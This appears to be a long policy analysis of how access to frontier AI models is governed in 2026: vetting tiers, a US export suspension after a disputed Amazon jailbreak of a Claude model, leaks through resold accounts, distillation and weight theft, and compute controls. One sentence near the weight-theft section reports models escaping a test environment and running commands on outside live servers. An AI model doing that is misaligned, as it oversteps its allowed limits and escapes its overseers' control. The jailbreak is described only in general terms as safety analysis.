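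Nationality is harder to verify than identity. To check identity, a provider only has to match a face to a document. Anthropic accepts driving licences, which generally don't state the holder's nationality. Passports do, but someone with two passports can choose which to show. US export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens, but a foreign passport doesn't indicate whether its holder has US permanent residence.

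An internet address is weak evidence of nationality, because it only suggests where a request came from, and a foreign national may well be in the United States. With a business account, the provider may know the company but not which employee is typing, and a single API account can carry requests from thousands of people. A provider could collect nationality documents in advance from a few hundred vetted users, but not overnight from everyone, which is why Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in June.

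### Should the companies decide?

AI companies can vet people quickly. In early October, Anthropic aimed to process Defense applications within seven business days, and it now aims for two. Companies also know which legitimate tasks their classifiers block, and they can draw finer distinctions than a law easily could. On Anthropic's business platforms, for example, an employer can give its penetration testers one tier, its other security staff a lower one, and everyone else none. AI companies can also rewrite the tiers when a new model changes the risks, without waiting for a legislature.

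Critics of company-run vetting can point out that the same company writes the rules, judges the applicants and sells the product. The complaint about secret criteria is only partly fair to Anthropic, which publishes a detailed list of acceptable evidence. But providing that evidence doesn't guarantee approval, and Anthropic has a lot of discretion in judging factors such as the "environment" an organisation operates in. An applicant rejected on that ground would find it hard to show that the decision was wrong.

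The commercial conflict is more concrete. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans customers' code for flaws, and has run it on Mythos since September. In October, other companies that wanted to build such a product on the less restricted models could only register their interest. Anthropic has since opened applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers prompt it. Anthropic has a safety reason for going slowly, because it can supervise its own product more closely than someone else's. But the rule also gave it a head start over companies that need its permission to build competing products on these models.

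Established organisations also find it easier to qualify because they already have the certificates, registry entries and security staff. An independent researcher, however skilled, cannot get past the Defense tier. Favouring organisations probably reduces risk, since they have more to lose and can supervise their staff. It also means vetters use reputation as a proxy for intent, which nobody can check directly.

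Outsiders cannot tell how well this substitution works. The published terms give no figures for how many applicants the companies approve or refuse, or how often vetted users misuse their access. Even a clean record would prove less than it seems to. Suppose that none of Glasswing's roughly 200 members had ever misused Mythos, and that Anthropic would have noticed if one had. If each member had an independent chance *p* of misusing it, the probability of seeing no cases would be

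(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰

which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 1.5%. A spotless record would therefore still be compatible with roughly one rogue member in every 70. The Cyber Verification Program admits many more users than Glasswing did, so it could produce a much better estimate, if Anthropic published the numbers and let someone else check how it counts misuse.

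## What happened when the US government restricted access to hosted models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government barred every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. Officials and the company disagreed about how serious the danger was, and much of the evidence comes from one side or the other.

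### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic and the administration already distrusted each other. Anthropic had wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and when the talks failed the administration labelled the company a "supply chain risk". *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a second dispute, over who could use Mythos. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

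Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. A source close to the company said officials knew of the launch in advance and did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic claims in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the government explicitly approved the release.

On June 11 Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

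A US official and a source at Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of June 12. The official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. The Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

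| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | A small group of partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | More than 100 US institutions |
| July 1 | The public | A set of US organisations, with more to follow |

The shutdown took less than five hours from the arrival of the letter, because only one company had to comply. A letter to a developer could not have cut off access to a model people had already downloaded. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic could have switched the models back on as quickly as it had shut them off, but the two sides first had to agree on what had gone wrong.

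### The disputed jailbreak

Amazon declined to discuss its report, so outsiders depend on accounts from people who have seen it. According to Anthropic, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

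Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak had almost no marginal risk, meaning it added almost nothing to what people could already do with existing tools. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had strong reasons to want this result.

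Some outsiders agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, as Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. These specialists found Anthropic's account plausible, though most signatories probably had not seen the report.

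Officials described a far more serious problem. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything. Officials did not publicly demonstrate the wider danger they described.

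The government's case rests partly on what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards, not only on what it produced in Amazon's tests. A jailbreak of GPT-5.5 can at worst release GPT-5.5's capabilities, whereas Anthropic itself called the model behind Fable's safeguards better at hacking than all but the most skilled humans. An official told Axios that other models had not passed the bar Mythos set. On this view, even a harmless demonstration could be a warning, because someone might extend the technique to more dangerous tasks. Anthropic's tests with weaker models can't rule that out. Its better reply is that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, despite thousands of hours of testing before launch by the company, outside firms, and the US and UK governments.

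Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials were also worried about a China-linked group's access to Mythos. If that was the main worry, a better classifier on Fable would not have addressed it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

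CAISI's publicly known view makes this harder to understand, though the source is again Anthropic. The company reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That would include the safeguards in place on June 12.

The fix was the new safeguard classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Officials got the fix they had asked for, and Anthropic could say that a software update had been enough.

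There was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on what it adds to existing tools. The two sides would probably still have argued about how many kinds of attack it helps with.

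### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for certain exports, which takes effect at once and without public consultation. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, according to Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Egan considered this letter unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world. He also found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation that the earlier Pentagon dispute was the reason. Sacks denied any connection.

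The order applied to people inside the United States through the concept of a "deemed export". If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India.

The engineer in this example sees the designs, whereas a person using Fable 5 sees only the model's answers, and the weights stay on the server. The legal dispute is largely about whether letting someone use the model this way counts as "releasing" it to them.

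BIS had long suggested that its export controls do not cover remote access to software. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access, suggesting that BIS did not already have that power.

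Commerce could answer that using a model is a slow way of copying it, because a rival can train its own model on enough of the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can sometimes recover a finished program's source code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't turn access to a program into a release, it is hard to see why it should turn access to a model into one.

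*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) was more sympathetic to the government. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers could qualify, such as instructions for attacking a computer system. That might justify controlling dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block such answers, which was the point in dispute.

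Lutnick cited two powers. One lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought there was some public evidence for the second concern, given what the models could reportedly do. But it found no precedent for using this power to require a licence for every foreigner, including people with no link to military intelligence.

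Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for the order. Export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and if officials feared that foreigners could obtain dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. This is a reasonable way to treat an emergency, but it doesn't give the government a legal power that Congress has not granted.

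Anthropic objected publicly but complied. On June 23 one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later. Even an order based on a weak legal theory can keep a model offline for 18 days, because courts rarely resolve such questions that quickly and a company that ignores the order risks prosecution.

### From a nationality ban to an approved list

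The order was meant to be selective, but even reliable nationality checks on Anthropic's own accounts would not have been enough to apply it that way. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that companies build these models into internal tools, so a foreign employee might use Fable without logging in to Claude. Every such company would have had to separate its staff by nationality. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the jailbreak.

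Lutnick's second letter, on June 26, let named organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the named organisations included more than 100 US companies and government agencies. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5 in the letter.

As a result, Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. This made some sense, because officials could go through its short list of customers one organisation at a time, while Fable was a consumer product with far too many users for that. The restored access excluded foreign organisations, including allies that had been using Mythos to defend their own networks.

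The list also fitted a policy the administration already had. On June 2, ten days before the first letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, published in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a review in three steps:

1. The NSA's director decides, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
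2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early to help secure critical infrastructure.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that this part of it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) still welcomed the benchmark, because a mandatory system would need a way to measure when a model had become dangerous.

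The review soon began to look less voluntary. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers because the government had asked it to. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the number at roughly 20, all approved by the administration. OpenAI said the model did not cross its own risk threshold and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

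OpenAI received a request with no licence requirement behind it, but it had just seen its main rival lose its two best models. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. This is close to an admission that the voluntary system depends on the threat of an export letter. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion from the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases, calling the system de facto involuntary preapproval.

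Informal approval has some advantages over a formal ban. It delayed GPT-5.6's wider launch by only 12 days, and nobody lost a tool they already relied on. But customers left off the list had no published criteria they could meet to get on it.

The administration finalised its framework for these reviews in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That month, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It also objected that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross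 it, and proposed that federally funded research centres assess models independently.

By December Anthropic was offering newer versions of both models, and the government was still helping it vet applicants for the Specialized cyber tier. The government can also still reimpose the controls it introduced in June. Lutnick reserved that right when he lifted them, in case circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three of these commitments: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. The law firm found no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

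### What a law would change

Members of both parties objected to how the government had acted. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to respond, and what Anthropic would have to do to restore access to its models. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that export law requires for emerging technologies. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required.

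Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. Anthropic did not object to this power, but complained that the June order followed no transparent process and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

By December 4, members of Congress had made three major proposals that would give the government a power like this by statute. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to the AI policy publication Transformer (*The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026).

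| Proposal | How it differs from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for some of their models' actions, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

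Under any of these, Anthropic would at least have known before the launch which regulator it was dealing with. The FRONTIER Act would leave developers less certain about what they have to achieve, because the government could block a model without having a binding safety standard to measure it against.

The MONITOR Act would move the decision to before release, when no customers depend on the model yet. This would have avoided much of the disruption in June, but it would not have caught the jailbreak, because Fable's safeguards had already been through government testing and Amazon's finding reached the government two days after launch. A regulator therefore also needs some power to act after release, when it will often have to decide quickly and on incomplete evidence.

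The SAFE AI Act could help provide evidence, since evaluators already working inside Anthropic might have been able to test Amazon's claims the same afternoon. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and developers now release new models every few months.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out Amodei's plan. Like the SAFE AI Act, it would put evaluators inside the labs. It would also require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The plan would cover models that no customer has used yet, which controls on public access cannot do. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would suit itself. Anthropic may well gain from rules that smaller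 rivals find expensive, but in June it lost more than any other company from the lack of rules.

Emergency action and due process are compatible if the emergency order is temporary. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, accepts that a president may need to restrict a model at short notice. It wants Congress to limit that power through mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Under such a law, the government could still have taken Fable 5 offline on the evening of June 12, but would then have had to produce its evidence and let a judge examine it.

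## How much leaks past controls on hosted models?

An order like the one in June 2026 can cut customers off from a hosted model, but it can't recover what people have already got from the model. Someone the provider would refuse can use the model through another person's account. A rival company can train its own model on the answers, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the provider.

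| Leak | What the outsider gets | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| False or resold account | Use of the model until the provider closes the account | Screen requests, limit their rate, keep records |
| Distillation | A different model with some of the same skills | Nothing, once the rival has the answers |
| Theft of weights | The whole model, without its safeguard classifiers | Nothing |

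The public figures on these leaks cover only what providers and governments caught.

### Resold accounts

Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China, but resellers do. They run many accounts and pass their customers' requests through them. Sign-up checks give the provider the reseller's details but no information about these customers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one the company banned.

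Resold requests still reach Anthropic's servers, where the classifiers check them. A reseller can hide a customer's nationality but can't hide a request for attack code. Resale therefore weakens rules about who may use a model more than rules about what they may do with it.

Criminals use resold access too. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It linked the attackers' lower costs to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency named Artex as the most prominent of these hacking tools. Martin reports no estimate of how many attacks used open models and how many used resold access.

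Such an estimate would be hard to make. Victims can see in their logs which commands arrived, but usually not which model generated them. A provider can recognise only the attacks that pass through its own servers. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a law firm's commentary, adds that sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. It is therefore unclear whether shutting down every reseller would stop most of these attacks or hardly any.

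### Why a model's answers are worth copying

Developers train a language model on questions paired with good answers, adjusting its weights to make each answer slightly more likely. After enough examples, the model can often solve similar problems it has never seen. Good examples are expensive when experts have to write and check them, but a strong model can produce them in bulk.

In distillation, a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs, so it never needs the stronger model's weights. The weaker model learns more from step-by-step reasoning than from answers alone, so companies that distil other firms' models try to obtain both. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way.

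A small distillation project needs few answers from a hosted model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 experiment at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

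Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the rival still needs a lot of computing power. The provider's classifiers also limit what the rival can copy directly, since it can't train on blocked answers. But general programming skill carries over to writing attack code, and the new model has none of the original's classifiers unless the rival adds some.

### Sixteen million exchanges

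In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had generated over 16 million exchanges.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, censorship-safe answers to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers, vision |
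| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools by AI agents |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for only about 1% of the traffic. The accounts across all three campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a provider that looked only for unusually heavy users would have missed many of them. According to Anthropic, the prompts in these campaigns differed from normal use in their volume, structure and focus. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

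Anthropic says it traced the campaigns to the laboratories with high confidence, partly from internet addresses and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. The evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders have to trust Anthropic's reading of logs that only it holds.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. So a leak like this can reach a provider's newest public model almost immediately.

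### The US advisory and China's reply

On September 8, 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

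Part of the agencies' account can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The error is a reason to want the underlying evidence, though it doesn't refute the wider charge.

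China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to "technological self-reliance" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures, the state-run Global Times reported (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The German broadcaster DW reported that the ministry had earlier claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

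The ministry is right that the technique is common, and it isn't illegal in itself. The American complaint is mainly about false accounts and broken terms of use. In July, US officials also told Chinese regulators that some of this activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side said it was open to acting in such cases but made no concrete commitments.

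### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on July 16. Six days later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said the company had built it by distilling Claude Fable 5. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) notes that he praised legitimate distillation, and that three other senior officials made similar claims of theft. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips through Thailand.

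*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, responded to the claims by saying that Fable had gone public on July 1, so the company would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days. It also reports objections from AI experts, who said that US officials had offered no proof and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

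Xian's joke leaves out Fable's first launch. Fable was public from June 9 to June 12, so Moonshot could have begun collecting answers 37 days before it released K3. That is still very little time to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, thought it almost impossible to train such a strong model that quickly using Fable (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

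But fine-tuning usually comes at the end of training and takes far less time than the rest. Moonshot could have built most of K3 earlier and used Fable's answers to improve it in the last few weeks. So it is plausible that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Fable's answers, but much less plausible that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable. The agencies repeated the allegation in September, calling the amount of Fable data "significant" without giving a figure.

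### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

If each of the 16 million exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens of useful text, distillation would have produced 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 900 times as many, according to its technical report. But it used only about 1.5 million examples in one important stage of fine-tuning, less than a tenth of the number of exchanges. Distilled answers would therefore be a tiny share of such a model's training data, but they could make up most of the data used near the end of training, when developers teach a model much of its reasoning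 and tool use. Those skills were among the main targets in Anthropic's account.

K3's results also count against the idea that copying explains nearly everything. The Information reported that K3 topped a coding leaderboard run by the testing company Arena, ahead of Fable 5. A model that only imitated Fable would be unlikely to beat it. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said the result challenged the view that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones.

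The two insiders' account fits this evidence better than the US official's, though nobody outside the laboratories can test it properly. A laboratory would have to train the same model with and without the distilled answers and publish both results. If the insiders are right, better account security would slow Chinese developers but not stop them.

### Stealing the weights

Distillation gives a rival some of a model's skills. A thief with the weights would have all of them, and could run the model without the provider's classifiers or the risk of an account ban.

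In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Should stop | Rough budget of one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | $10 million |
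| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

RAND thought that reaching the fifth level would take years and require help from national security agencies. When Anthropic activated stricter protections in May 2025, it said they were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers outside governments and did not cover the most sophisticated insiders and states. That is roughly the third level. Google DeepMind's safety framework that year recommended RAND levels for models with particular capabilities, without claiming to meet them. These published standards left the weights exposed to the attackers most able to steal and use them.

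Model weights are large files, so limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, as Anthropic does, makes them slower to steal. At a limit of one gigabyte an hour, a thief would need about 54 days to extract a file the size of DeepSeek v3's, which is 1.3 terabytes, and might well be noticed before then.

Two incidents in 2026 tested the laboratories' wider security. In October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, TechSpot reported. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. The security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said it had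 not exposed weights and that Cathedral overstated the risk.

If the companies are right, their most valuable files were better protected than their offices and email. This is only partly reassuring, because a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

AI may also make RAND's budgets out of date, because an attack that once needed a large team may now need only a few people with a capable model. A laboratory could therefore become less secure even if its defences stayed the same. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and run commands on the live servers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

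### What the countermeasures cost

Providers can look for suspicious patterns across accounts. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions used far more heavily than normal, but a startup's account could look much the same on the day it launches a product. Anthropic has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and startups because fraudsters exploited these most often, which means more paperwork for honest students and small companies.

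Sharing information helps providers counter campaigns that spread their requests over several of them. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes a mechanism that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up to coordinate against distillation. But if one provider wrongly flags a customer, sharing that information could lead the others to flag the customer too.

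The agencies' most troubling recommendation is that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. A customer whose request is openly blocked knows to complain or go elsewhere, but one who gets a quietly worse answer may put it into a product. Independent testers are especially at risk because, like distillers, they send thousands of similar prompts. According to the agencies, distillers already check answers for such tampering, so the tactic might fool honest users more often than distillers. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers, which would be much better if it works.

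### Is the provider the cheapest guard?

Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an article on a law and economics blog, that the provider is probably the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. The provider sees account creation, payments, proxies and request patterns long before a regulator could. Stout treats Moonshot's alleged copying of Fable as a failure of API security and objects to restricting open models in response, because that would protect American companies from the results of their own weak security and give them less reason to improve it.

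The MiniMax case supports him on detection, since no regulator could have spotted the campaign while it was under way without Anthropic's logs. But MiniMax had already collected millions of answers, which shows the limits of a provider acting alone. Governments and cloud companies have to help, because a provider can close accounts but can't arrest a reseller abroad or see the requests a distiller sends to its competitors.

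Whether providers have enough incentive to stop a leak depends on the kind of leak. They have good reason to stop distillation, which strengthens their rivals. They also have some reason to stop resellers who share one flat-rate subscription among many people, since heavy use may cost more than the subscription brings in. They have less reason to stop a reseller who pays for every token, because that reseller is a profitable customer, and if one of its users attacks a hospital, the hospital suffers most of the harm.

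Suppose a leak costs a provider $20 million a year and everyone else $50 million, and closing it would cost the provider $30 million. Closing it would save society $40 million overall but leave the provider $10 million worse off. Strict checks also drive away some honest customers, and Anthropic's retreat on data retention suggests that a provider finds it hard to stay stricter than its competitors.

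Stout wants companies to tighten their APIs and "let competition do the rest". Competition gives them a reason to protect their own advantage, but much less reason to protect the hospital. His argument about who can prevent the harm most cheaply therefore also supports holding providers responsible when they neglect to prevent it, for instance through liability or a minimum security standard for all of them.

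## Can limits on computing power decide who trains and runs models?

A rival that distils a hosted model still needs chips to train its own, and a thief who copies the weights needs chips to run them. Governments can therefore try to control the chips. The United States does this more than any other country, mostly to hold back AI development in China. In November 2026 it extended its controls on buying chips to cover renting them.

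### Why chips are easier to control than files

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the standard argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Large collections of AI chips are detectable because they fill buildings and draw a lot of electricity. The chips are excludable, since a chip that one company is using is not available to another, whereas anyone can copy a file. Chips are also quantifiable, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the chips' finest features.

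"Quantifiable" means that an outsider can estimate the size of a training run from a few facts about the hardware:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. So 10,000 H100s running for 30 days (2.6 million seconds) would do about 10²⁵ operations. A cloud company could estimate this total from its billing records, without reading any of the customer's data.

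Limits on computing power are more likely to control who trains models than who runs them. Training a leading model takes thousands of closely connected chips running for weeks or months. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and a small model can run on a laptop.

### From the factory to the customer

Suppose TSMC makes a chip for Nvidia, a data centre in Malaysia buys it, and a startup in Shanghai rents it to train a model. The US government claims legal authority over every step because the chip depends on American technology wherever it is made, and a different rule applies to each step.

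| Link | Control | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless it can show otherwise | US rule, tightened in November |
| Exporter | Needs a licence to ship to China, to Chinese companies elsewhere, and to five more countries | US rule, extended in November |
| Data centre | Needs a licence to supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | US rule, new in November |
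| Cloud customer | Must show who owns and controls it | Part of the November rule; scholars want wider checks |
| Training run | Triggers extra duties for the developer above a threshold | Law in the EU and California |
| The chip itself | Could report its location or refuse unlicensed work | Partly available, mostly only designed |

"Chinese companies" here means companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The US rules treat Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo the same way.

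### What Chinese companies may buy

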